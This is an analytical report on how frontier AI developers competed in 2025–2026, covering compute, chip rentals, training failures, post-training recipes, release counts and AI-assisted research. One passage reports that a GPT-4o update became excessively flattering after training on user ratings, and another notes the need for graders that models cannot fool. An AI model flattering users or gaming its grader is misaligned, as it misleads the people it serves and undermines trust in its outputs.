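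Anthropic put a larger share of its compute into research than OpenAI did in 2025. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and research and about $2.7 billion on inference, a split of 60 to 40. Anthropic now publicly reports three things about its pace of development: how it allocates compute, how much of its AI research is done by AI, and how well it oversees its AI agents. Anthropic writes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect the numbers to shift if developers coordinated to slow down.

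The difference in allocation narrows the gap with OpenAI. Half of OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents is 0.87 million for research, and 60% of 1.19 million is 0.71 million. By this rough calculation, OpenAI had 46% more compute overall at the end of 2025 but only about 22% more for research. Measured by spending over the whole year, OpenAI's research advantage was larger, about two to one.

How much faster should that make OpenAI's research? Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the rate of improvement in AI software is proportional to

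*L*^0.55 × *K*^0.45,

where *L* is research labour, by people or by AI, and *K* is research compute. Doubling the compute alone makes progress 1.37 times as fast, because researchers run out of good experiments to try. With equal labour, OpenAI's advantage in research compute would have made its progress between 9% and 36% faster than Anthropic's, depending on whether one counts chips or dollars. Better researchers, or better tools for them, could make up for that. The exponents are assumptions, however, and a company that was short of compute might gain more from extra chips than they imply.

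### Anthropic's lead with less compute

Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI in November 2026 even though OpenAI had more compute, so compute did not decide the order. The compute used in frontier training runs has grown 4 to 5 times a year, according to Epoch AI, though data on closed models are scarce after early 2025. At 4.5 times a year, OpenAI's 46% advantage equals three months' growth. Assuming that all progress came from compute, which gives an upper limit, OpenAI would have led by three months, or about 3.6 ECI points. Using the ratio of the two companies' 2025 cloud bills would raise that to seven months. When Claude Fable 5.2 was released, it was five points ahead of OpenAI's best released model, and OpenAI caught up eight days later.

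The December 2025 figures may be too old, since Fable 5.2 appeared eleven months later and Anthropic had been buying compute rapidly. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's compute spending has been growing fourfold a year, against threefold for OpenAI, and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic had spent $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI also cites outside forecasts that each company would have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, which would put them about level.

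This explains part of the result, but Anthropic had probably not caught up by the time it was developing Fable 5.2. It spent about $3 billion on compute in the first quarter of 2026 and $5.6 billion in the second, so its total for the first nine months was around $18 billion. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion over the year, which would be $37.5 billion by the end of September if spread evenly, or about $32 billion if spending grew steadily at its usual threefold pace. On either estimate, Anthropic had spent only about half as much, or a little more. Its spending may also overstate how many chips it got in the third quarter, because it paid unusually high prices for some of them.

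The timing within 2026 does not fit the simple idea that more compute brings a bigger lead, either. Anthropic's compute bill rose by about 75% from the second quarter to the third. Yet *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's prospectus for its stock-market listing, describes the third quarter as a rough patch in which Anthropic's models compared less well with OpenAI's in practice. A delay of a few months before extra chips help could explain both the weak summer and the record in November, but so could ordinary variation between models.

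Another reply looks at research compute rather than the size of final training runs. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to help from AI. Tadepalli objects that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments. In Greenblatt's formula, quadrupling research compute makes progress about 1.9 times as fast, even with the same labour. Allowing for such an increase brings the share of the speed-up due to AI below 50%.

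The disagreement is hard to settle from outside. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence its researchers had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Tadepalli's argument also implies that Anthropic has so much compute partly because of better AI tools, since it would have had less reason to buy so many chips if its researchers could not keep them busy.

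Revenue from successful models similarly pays for more compute. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in the year to September 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). That growth came from selling models it had built with less compute than OpenAI. So if the two companies now have about the same amount of compute, much of Anthropic's is a result of its good models and cannot have caused them.

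The case does not refute the study by Mertens and colleagues, because Anthropic was never short of compute by the standards of the whole industry. It had the third-largest supply of the five, and its disadvantage relative to OpenAI was small compared with the 5,000-fold growth that drove progress at the frontier. Plausibly, a company needs compute on roughly the same scale as its largest rivals, but within a factor of about two, other things can decide who leads, including the choice of experiments and the quality of post-training.

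### Renting from rivals

The comparison so far has ignored who owns the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent most of it from cloud companies, which can raise prices when a contract ends or decide they need the capacity themselves.

Anthropic's main cloud providers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also sell their own AI products, which gives them a reason to put their own needs first. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that they might do so, and that they might learn things from its compute requirements that would help them compete (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). But all three have invested in Anthropic and buy its models, so they would also lose something if its supply failed.

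The clearest example of renting from a rival is Colossus 1, a data centre that xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole site, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of the newer Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone has a quarter as much compute as Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. The yearly price is more than twice Anthropic's 2025 compute bill, and Epoch AI suspects that it includes a large premium. By October the companies had signed deals worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029.

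xAI had built one of the largest AI data centres in the world without getting a leading model out of it, and a competitor with better models then found it worthwhile to pay heavily for the same chips. Compute that a company can rent out is also less of a barrier to its rivals. A newcomer with enough money doesn't need to build anything, at least while some owner would rather have the rent than the capacity.

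Ownership does not guarantee DeepMind a steady supply either, because Google can earn money by renting chips to outsiders. Anthropic has committed about $121 billion to Google's cloud, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Some of the chips that Google could have given its own researchers therefore go to one of their strongest competitors. But Google's management can change the balance over time, whereas Anthropic depends on a contract.

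Anthropic has tried to reduce this dependence. It spent years building software that assigns work to chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so that no single supplier can stop all of it. It has also started Anthropic Direct, a programme in which partners find the land and power and run the data centres while Anthropic leases the capacity. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five-year leases. Anthropic is still renting, but for years at a time and with more say over how the sites are used. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026), a newsletter article on the data-centre business, reports that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 while signing $321.4 billion of leases that had yet to begin.

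### Prices, late deliveries and customers

Long contracts cost less per chip but require a company to guess its needs years ahead. Anthropic's results for the third quarter of 2026 suggest how expensive it is to guess too low. It had $5 billion of compute under short-term commitments that quarter, about half of its total compute bill, and told investors that this "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year deals. Total compute costs rose from about 48% of revenue in the second quarter to 58% in the third (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*). Along with a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations, the expensive compute turned an operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million.

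Guessing too high is also dangerous. Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases now total about $895 billion, almost all for compute and infrastructure. At its third-quarter rate, spending that much would take more than 22 years. Kahn (2026) stresses in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers have made no matching commitment and can leave at any time. A company that loses its lead could therefore still owe payments it had planned to make from the revenue it expected to earn as leader.

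Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly price of renting a GPU, the type of chip most AI companies use, had risen about 30% that year, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause. At the higher price, a fixed budget buys 23% fewer hours. If a company cut its experiments by that much and kept everything else the same, Greenblatt's formula would make its research about 11% slower. Developers that own their chips or signed long contracts before the rise avoid the higher price, although owners still give up the higher rent they could have charged.

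Late delivery can matter more than price for a company that is growing quickly. Suppose a developer plans to quadruple its compute over a year, at a steady rate, and every delivery slips by three months. At any date it then has 4^(−1/4), or 71%, of the compute it planned to have, the same shortfall as losing 29% of its chips. Such delays are realistic. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it needed about three months to install hardware after receiving it, though it had cut this to weeks by the end of that year.

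Customers compete with researchers for the chips that do arrive. When demand jumps, a developer can slow its service, turn customers away or take chips from experiments. Suppose it uses half its compute for research and moves a tenth of the total to customers. Research then loses a fifth of its chips and, by the same formula, becomes about 10% slower. The developer also earns more and may be able to buy replacements later. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Better chips and software have eased the pressure somewhat. Epoch AI calculates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold.

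Growth has so far allowed OpenAI to serve more customers without reducing the compute it uses for research. Research fell from about three-quarters of its compute in 2024 to half in 2025, but total compute more than quadrupled, so compute for research still roughly tripled. There is little evidence on whether research would have gone faster with a steadier supply. Anthropic's filings include prices and commitments, but these don't show how many experiments its researchers postponed for lack of chips, or whether any postponed experiment delayed a model.

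### Interruptions in long training runs

Even chips that have been delivered and assigned to the right team sometimes fail. In inference, a failure does little harm because another chip can handle the request. In pretraining, thousands of chips work on the same calculation and constantly exchange results, so one broken chip can stop them all. Engineers limit the lost work by regularly saving a copy of the model, called a checkpoint. After a failure, they replace the faulty part, load the last checkpoint and repeat the work done since then.

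Meta reported in its 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models that pretraining of the largest model, on about 16,000 H100 chips, stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. That is roughly once every three hours, mostly because of hardware problems. Meta had automated most of the recovery, and the chips still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training.

How much failures stretch a run depends on how often they happen and how much time each one wastes. If a run needs *T* days of useful computing, a failure happens every *F* minutes on average, and each failure wastes *W* minutes, the run takes

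*T*/(1 − *W*/*F*)

days. Take a run that needs 90 days, with a failure every 180 minutes. If the engineers save a checkpoint every 30 minutes, a failure destroys 15 minutes of work on average, and restarting might take another 10. Each failure then wastes 25 minutes, or 14% of the time between failures, and the run takes about 104 days.

A larger cluster makes the problem worse. With twice as many chips, the run would take 45 days without failures, but something would break every 90 minutes. Losing 25 minutes to each failure would stretch the run to 62 days, so doubling the chips would make it only 1.7 times as fast. Cutting the loss to 8 minutes per failure would shorten the run to 49 days, saving almost two weeks. Good recovery software is therefore worth a considerable number of chips, and its value rises as clusters grow. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest single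 data centre has doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 opened in August 2024, though part of that growth comes from more powerful chips rather than more of them.

At the recent pace of progress, two weeks is worth about half an ECI point. That is small compared with the lead Fable 5.2 had in November, but Anthropic kept that lead for less than two weeks. Failures would matter more if a company's engineers handled them much worse than its rivals' engineers did, or if a fault spoiled a run and nobody noticed for weeks. It is unknown whether the leading developers differ much in how failures affect them. Meta's figures come from a single run more than two years ago, so they cannot show whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google loses the least time to failures today.

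## How do fast post-training cycles improve models, and do the leaders run them faster?

Among companies with similar compute, the quality of post-training may decide who leads. A company can repeat post-training more often than pretraining because it can reuse one base model for many rounds. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, report that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on a single base model, GPT-4o, and got 18 months of progress from post-training alone. If they are right, OpenAI used post-training to keep up with rivals that were still gaining from bigger pretraining runs.

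The leading American companies publish little about their post-training. Several Chinese developers and Nvidia publish much more, and Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers* (2026) compares their recipes. It is a conversation between Timbers and Nathan Lambert, who worked together on the open Olmo models at the research institute Ai2.

### From examples to preferences

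Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. The model still learns to predict the next token, as in pretraining, but from a much smaller collection of good answers written by people or other models. This teaches it to respond to a question with an answer in the right form. However, it only learns to imitate, and gets no feedback on which of its own answers are bad.

Preference training adds that information. People find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a perfect one, so OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT from 2022, used such comparisons to train a second model, the reward model. The reward model gives every answer a score *r*, chosen so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

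σ(*r*_A − *r*_B),

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in the ECI. A one-point difference means that 73% of judges would prefer A. Reinforcement learning then pushes the main model towards answers with high scores.

Developers soon broke this into repeated rounds, and Meta ran six for Llama 3 in 2024. In each round, the model wrote several answers to every question and the reward model picked the best. Meta then trained the model on those answers, and after that on pairs of better and worse ones. The best models from one round wrote the answers for the next.

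### Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers

DeepSeek's R1 made RL the centre of post-training in January 2025. DeepSeek used tasks that a computer can check, so nobody had to compare answers by hand. In DeepSeek's method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the model attempts each problem several times, and every attempt gets the score

(*r* − mean)/standard deviation,

where *r* is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the whole group. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, each success scores +1.73 and each failure −0.58. A positive score makes an attempt's text more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Useful problems are therefore those the model can solve some of the time, and they change as it improves.

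Reasoning training produced very large early gains. According to Epoch AI, R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with RL alone, improved from 10% to 71% on a 2024 school mathematics competition over 8,000 training steps. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on a test of graduate-level science questions, against 48% for GPT-4o. Yet o1's reasoning training probably used less than a tenth as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining. Some of o1's advantage came from reasoning for longer before answering.

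The finished R1 took several more steps. DeepSeek briefly trained the base model on supervised examples, then ran RL on reasoning problems. It collected the resulting model's best answers, used them as supervised examples for the next round of training, and ran RL again.

Developers must train agents on longer tasks, in which the model clicks a button, runs a program or searches the web, then reads the result and chooses the next action. They build environments for this, such as a copy of a shopping site or a software project with a known bug, and a grader checks the environment's final state. A single score covers hundreds of actions, so it is hard to tell which ones helped.

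Unreliable tools make that harder. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun et al., 2026) reports that models trained to plan trips with tools got worse without a stable environment. It also found that small models needed rewards for intermediate stages, while larger ones learned well from simpler rewards.

### Training specialists and merging them

By 2026, developers wanted a single model to be good at mathematics, programming, web search and office work. When all of these are trained in one RL run, improving one skill eventually makes the model worse at another. Z.ai handled this in GLM-5 by running RL in stages, first on reasoning, then on agent tasks, then on general use, with distillation between stages. Moonshot instead trained Kimi K2.5 on coding, vision, reasoning and agent tasks together.

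Xiaomi, the Chinese phone maker, took another route with MiMo-V2-Flash. It made several copies of the model, trained each into a specialist in one field with supervised examples and RL, and then used about six of these specialists as teachers for one general student. The method has the cumbersome name multi-teacher on-policy distillation. "On-policy" means that the student writes its own answers and the teachers only assess them. For every token the student writes, the training program asks how likely the relevant teacher would have been to write it, and reduces

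log *p*(student) − log *p*(teacher),

averaged over the student's text. If the student gave a token a 50% chance and the teacher would have given it 5%, the difference is log 10, or 2.3, and training makes the student less likely to write that token there. Ordinary RL gives one score for a whole answer, whereas a teacher gives feedback on each of its thousands of tokens. The student also gets corrections on its own mistakes, which it would not meet by copying a teacher's finished work.

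DeepSeek's releases show how quickly post-training changed. The table gives the main stages after pretraining, as summarised in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026).

| Model | Date | Main stages |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | Examples, reasoning RL, training on its own best answers, final RL |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | December 2025 | Six specialists, supervised training on their answers, one mixed RL run |
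| MiMo-V2-Flash | January 2026 | Examples, about six specialists, token-by-token distillation |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Text examples, joint RL on text and images |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | Examples, reasoning RL, agent RL, general RL |
| DeepSeek V4 | April 2026 | More than ten specialists, token-by-token distillation |

Merging does not always work. Nvidia used more than ten specialist teachers for Nemotron 3 Ultra and found that it could not simply combine teachers whose earlier training had differed a lot from the student's. The student produced text unlike the text those teachers had been trained on, so their feedback on it was poor. This mismatch arose because Nvidia had developed the teachers and the student at the same time. Nvidia merged the teachers in two rounds, but the student still usually scored below each teacher in that teacher's field.

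It is also unclear how much the token-by-token method adds. Microsoft combined three specialist models into MAI-Thinking-1 by training on their written answers instead, and Timbers has not seen good evidence on how much worse that is. Timbers suspects that some recipe changes follow fashion more than careful experiments. For example, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 use opposite schedules for the randomness of the model's attempts, one from high to low and the other from low to high, and each developer presents its own as the right one.

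### Why post-training allows short cycles

A round of RL can take far less compute than pretraining. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts the RL training of R1-Zero at 100,000 chip-hours, or 3.75% of what its pretraining took. On 1,000 chips, that is about four days of RL after 111 days of pretraining. Epoch AI estimates the RL share at a fifth of the pretraining compute, which would take about three weeks on the same chips. On either figure, a team could try several versions of the RL stage in the time it takes to pretrain one new base model.

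Training specialist models in parallel and then merging them shortens the cycle further. Three RL stages of three weeks each take nine weeks in sequence. Three specialists trained in parallel take three weeks, and if merging them takes two more, the developer has a new model after five. If one run fails, its team loses three weeks of work, but the other runs are unaffected. The total compute is about the same, but the developer needs three times as many chips at once and three skilled teams.

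A large staff is therefore worth more under the new recipes than under the old ones. Lambert describes modern post-training as "wrangling an org chart". A frontier developer can give every field its own team. Ai2, a small institute, released Olmo 3, which included reasoning, about ten months after R1. It used a simple three-stage recipe, which Lambert attributes partly to the institute's limited size.

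### What slows the cycles down

Task length limits how fast an RL run can finish, because more chips allow more attempts at once but don't shorten each attempt. Suppose a run needs 1,000 updates of the weights and every update waits for a fresh batch of attempts. The run takes three and a half days if each attempt takes five minutes, and 125 days if each takes three hours.

Developers avoid some of this delay by having some chips generate attempts while others update the weights, so the attempts come from a slightly outdated version of the model. Khatri and colleagues found that letting the updates run up to eight steps ahead worked best. With eight updates per three-hour attempt, the run above would take about 16 days. But they tested this on maths problems that take minutes, and the same lag may do more harm on long jobs.

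Hard tasks also need more attempts. Suppose a model solves a problem 1% of the time. With 8 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 8%, so the model usually learns nothing. The chance rises to 47% with 64 attempts and above 99% with 512. As models improve and developers give them longer and harder tasks, they need more attempts and each attempt takes longer. Kourabi and Patel add that running many attempts at once slows each one down, because they share the chips' capacity.

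Good tasks are also scarce. Pretraining could draw on the whole internet, but developers have to construct most RL tasks. Kourabi and Patel describe how SWE-rebench, a public project, builds tasks from 450,000 changes that programmers made to open-source software. It keeps a change only if at least one test failed before it, all the failing tests passed afterwards, and nothing else broke. These and other filters leave 21,336 tasks, fewer than 5% of the original changes. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from the same kind of source for V3.2.

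Outside programming, people have to write the tasks and the marking schemes. More than 35 companies now sell training environments, and doctors, lawyers and accountants supply expertise through contractors. A copy of one website costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. Even 500 would cost only $10 million, which is little compared with OpenAI's spending on research compute, so the price alone would not stop a frontier developer from buying them. It is harder to find enough varied tasks with graders that a model cannot fool. A lead here could last for a while, since many sellers work for only one to three customers, often on exclusive terms. But some also sell to Chinese developers, and Kourabi and Patel think these purchases contributed a lot to Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6.

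### How much more RL improves a model

Khatri and colleagues made the first large public study of how results grow with RL compute, spending more than 400,000 chip-hours. They mostly trained a model with 8 billion weights on maths problems. Every 100 steps they tested it on 1,000 problems they had kept out of the training, with 16 attempts at each. The share of correct attempts, *R*, followed an S-shaped curve:

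*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀)/(1 + (*C*_mid/*C*)^*B*).

Here *C* is the compute spent on RL so far and *R*₀ is the score at the start. *A* is the ceiling, the score the run would approach with unlimited compute. *C*_mid is the compute at which the run has made half of its possible gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is.

For the best recipe, ScaleRL, *A* was 0.61 and *B* was about 2. With these values, a model that starts at 30% reaches 46% at *C*_mid, 55% at twice that compute, 59% at four times and just over 60% at eight times. A model trained on a fixed set of problems therefore improves quickly and then almost stops. Further gains require new problems, a better recipe or a bigger model.

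The training recipe can matter more than the amount of compute. The chips that generate attempts and the chips that update the weights calculate slightly different probabilities for the same text. In an early version of the recipe, these differences limited the ceiling to 0.52, so no amount of extra compute would have taken that version to 0.55. Calculating one layer of the model more precisely raised the ceiling to 0.61. In the finished recipe, however, removing any one improvement hardly changed the ceiling and mostly made training less efficient. Repeated runs of the same recipe differed by about 0.02, so very small differences between recipes mean little.

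Short experiments can also mislead. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed progress at first but led to a higher final score. Larger batches of problems had the same effect. A team that judged by the first few days would have rejected both changes. Fitting the curve to the first half of a run reduces this risk, because it let Khatri and colleagues predict the second half closely. In the largest test, data from the first 50,000 chip-hours predicted the result at 100,000. A developer with a reliable curve can stop a poor run early and start the next one, which shortens its cycles without more chips.

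Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, studied how to divide the compute within a training run, using about 120,000 chip-hours on three models with 4 to 8 billion weights. Total compute is the number of problems per update, times the attempts per problem, times the number of updates. As total compute grew, more attempts per problem improved results, up to a limit. In one set of experiments, 512 attempts did better than any larger number, even 2,048. Extra attempts made the model more reliable on easy problems and helped it find rare solutions on hard ones, but they could not make up for too few updates. Since attempts can run side by side and updates have to follow one another, a company with twice the chips cannot expect to finish in half the time.

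A better base model also gains more from RL. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, using chess because they could feasibly repeat the whole training process. They pretrained models of up to 1 billion weights on human games, gave them examples of reasoning, and ran RL on chess puzzles. Models with lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of RL, and models that had seen more games also improved faster. They found the same pattern in a check with a 1-billion-weight language model trained on mathematics.

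As total compute grew, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% for the smallest chess model in that comparison. But RL mainly raised the chance that the first attempt was right. When the larger models had 16 attempts at each puzzle, RL barely increased the number they solved at least once, and sometimes reduced it, while more pretraining often helped. A developer that relies on post-training alone may therefore get a model that is more reliable but finds few new solutions. On the hardest puzzles, however, RL brought out some correct moves that the model had almost never produced before.

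RL may be less predictable outside mathematics. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play two computer games and used small experiments to predict the agents' strength at up to 100 times the compute. In one game, the best model size did not rise steadily with compute, and they argue against assuming that scaling is predictable in every environment. A developer moving from maths to, say, accounting may have to test again how much RL helps.

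The rapid expansion of RL was partly a one-off. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, or at least 250-fold a year. That was possible only while RL used a small part of a company's training compute. Once RL takes up a large share, it can grow only about as fast as the company's supply of chips.

### Small models and large ones

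A developer can shorten its cycles by using a smaller model. Generating a token takes about two arithmetic operations for every weight the model uses, so a model half the size can make twice as many attempts on the same chips. It may also fit on simpler machines. But a larger model learns more from each attempt. In the study by Khatri and colleagues, a larger model that uses 17 billion weights per token surpassed the 8-billion-weight model using a sixth as much RL compute, and its performance ceiling was much higher.

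*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) compared models from 0.5 to 72 billion weights on mathematics and found that the advantage of size shrinks as models grow. That advantage also depends on the task. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) found that on some tasks models soon reach a limit set by their size, whatever the post-training, while in mathematics the limit keeps rising over time. So more rounds of post-training should help a small model more in mathematics than on tasks where size sets the limit. They may also help on long agent tasks. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) reports that an agent with 35 billion weights matched models with a trillion after training on such tasks.

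Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* lists it at half the price of Fable 5, the company's strongest general model at the time. Opus 5 still beat every other model on the programming test Frontier-Bench, and more than doubled the score of its predecessor, Opus 4.8. On CursorBench, another programming test, it came within 0.5% of Fable 5's best result at half the cost per task.

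If Opus 5 is the smaller model, as its price suggests, Anthropic may have used the savings to run more rounds of RL on it. Latent Space's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) offers another explanation, that Anthropic distilled Fable into it. Both could be true, since a company could train a large model once, then use it to teach a smaller one that is updated more often. But Anthropic's announcement doesn't give Opus 5's size or training method, and its price also reflects demand and profit margins.

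The price per token can also exaggerate the savings. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 5 Is Highly Capable, But Is No Mythos* that Opus 5 often costs more than half as much as Fable to run on benchmarks, probably because testers set it to think for too long. The same would apply in training, where a model half the size that writes twice as many tokens per attempt would make no more attempts per hour than the larger one.

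Later releases suggest that neither approach has won. On the ECI, Opus 5.5 was ahead of Fable 5.1 in October, and Fable 5.2 passed both in November. Anthropic's cheaper Opus line therefore overtook the more expensive Fable line and fell behind again within weeks. That would fit a pattern in which the smaller model improves in quick steps and the larger one in bigger, rarer ones, but two changes of order are too few to confirm it.

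### Do users' conversations improve the next model?

A popular model gives its developer information that rivals lack. User ratings can train a reward model, records of real requests show which tasks are worth building environments for, and a programming tool can record whether people keep the code it writes.

Kourabi and Patel say user data let Cursor and Windsurf, two makers of programming tools, train competitive models without a frontier developer's resources. They also expect Google to benefit, because it can see how hundreds of millions of people work in Docs, Sheets and Gmail. They give no measurements for either claim. According to Interconnects, Cursor also used distillation from teacher models together with RL, so its success does not show how much the user data contributed.

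Other evidence suggests the effect is modest. FutureSearch ranked Anthropic last for data but first for its models. RL also seems to need fewer different examples than one might expect. Wu and colleagues got their best results with about 1,000 tasks of mixed difficulty. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* found that when problems are scarce, the total amount of practice matters more than how many of the problems are new. More conversations may therefore help less in fields where a computer can check the answers than in style, judgement and office work, where it can't.

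User data can make a model worse. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. People like to hear that they are right, so training a model on their approval teaches it to agree with them. ChinaTalk's *The AI Attention War*, an interview with Lambert, treats the problem as part of a wider trend towards keeping users engaged.

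A convincing test would be to post-train two copies of the same base model, one with a company's user data and one without, and compare them on tasks neither had seen. A frontier developer could do this easily, but no such comparison is public. The claim that users give the leader a growing advantage rests on plausible reasoning and the opinions of people in the industry.

### Counting releases

Outsiders cannot see how often a company completes a round of post-training, so they count releases. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) counted 6 major models from Anthropic in the year to June 2026, 5 from OpenAI, 4 from Google, 2 from DeepSeek and none from Meta. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had steadily sped up their releases. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) measured the days between releases up to mid-July.

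| Developer | Releases in the year to June 2026 (SwiftAlerts) | Average gap in 2024 (Segreto) | Average gap in 2025 | Average gap in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 | 116 days | 55 days | 29 days |
| OpenAI | 5 | 103 days | 52 days | 35 days |

Both counts show the two companies releasing models faster, but they differ on how fast. A gap of 29 days means more than 12 releases a year, twice the number SwiftAlerts gives Anthropic. Part of the difference arises because SwiftAlerts included the slower second half of 2025. The counts also conflict on Google, since SwiftAlerts reported a burst of releases in the second quarter of 2026, while Segreto found that the gaps between Google's releases had widened that year.

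The June count also breaks its own rules. It is supposed to exclude point releases (small updates to an existing version), but it includes GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. It gives DeepSeek two releases, but DeepSeek released V3.1, V3.2 and V4 in the twelve months to June 2026, which makes three with point releases or one without. The count of zero for Meta is out of date. By 17 October, Interconnects was running the headline "Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed".

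Anthropic's release pace depends on which launches are counted. The company released Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025 (Willison, 2025, *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*). Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 followed, then Fable 5, and Opus 5 on 24 July 2026. Those six launches in 242 days average one every 48 days. Including Sonnet 5, a model from Anthropic's mid-priced line, lowers the average to 40 days. Counting only whole-number versions leaves three launches in eight months. Opus 5 counts the same as the smallest update in these tallies, even though it more than doubled its predecessor's score on Frontier-Bench.

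Anthropic and OpenAI released their later models at similar rates. From Opus 5 to Fable 5.2 on 9 November, Anthropic launched four main models, one every 36 days. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July (Willison, 2026), followed by GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and, in mid-November, GPT-6.2. Those four came 36 to 46 days apart on average, depending on when in July GPT-5.6 launched. These counts are too small to support a fine ranking. If releases came at random, a company that averaged six a year would often have four or eight in a single year.

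The time between releases can be shorter than the time it takes to make a model. A company that needs six months for each model can release one every month if it has six in progress at different stages. Twice the money and staff could double its releases without shortening any cycle. Lambert wrote in Interconnects (May 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI were only then getting up to speed in their iterations, and that most Chinese developers lacked the resources to follow. A gap in release rates between those groups may therefore reflect only their budgets. AI tools that help researchers could also raise the rate, and we can't tell these causes apart by counting releases.

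Companies also consider their rivals' releases when choosing their own release dates. OpenAI and Anthropic launched GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day, 5 February 2026, as Lambert noted. In November 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all released major models within about a week. The three companies are unlikely to have finished work so close together by chance, so at least some of them probably delayed or rushed a release.

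Segreto points to another cause that can happen only once. Companies used to save improvements for one big annual launch and now release them as they come. This raises the number of releases even if the models improve no faster. If a company gains 14 ECI points a year and goes from two releases to seven, each release brings two points instead of seven.

Measuring the gain over time avoids this problem. Epoch AI drew straight lines between record-setting models so that frequent releases would not look like faster progress, and it still found the speed-up that came with reasoning models. Developers were expanding RL at the time, but models were also starting to produce longer reasoning before answering, so the speed-up can't be attributed to training alone.

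The same approach suggests that Anthropic improved faster than average in late 2026. Its best score rose 11.5 points in about five months, from 162.5 with Fable 5 in June to 174 with Fable 5.2 in November. At the field's average pace, it would have risen about six points. Each score has an error of around three points, so the true gain could be between 7 and 16. But OpenAI matched Anthropic's score almost immediately, so Anthropic is unlikely to have been working much faster than its closest rival. New base models could also explain part of the gain at either company, and the index cannot separate their effect from that of faster post-training.

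## Does using AI to build AI speed up the leader?

Another reason Anthropic improved faster than average in late 2026 could be that its models helped build the next ones. There is now fairly good evidence that AI speeds up progress at Anthropic. There is much less evidence that it helps the leader more than the companies just behind, which it would have to do for the leader's advantage to compound.

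### What AI does for researchers

Researchers at frontier developers use coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct programs on their own. An agent might change the training code to try out an idea, set up the experiment and watch the run for faults. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system. OpenAI wants a full automated AI researcher by March 2028.

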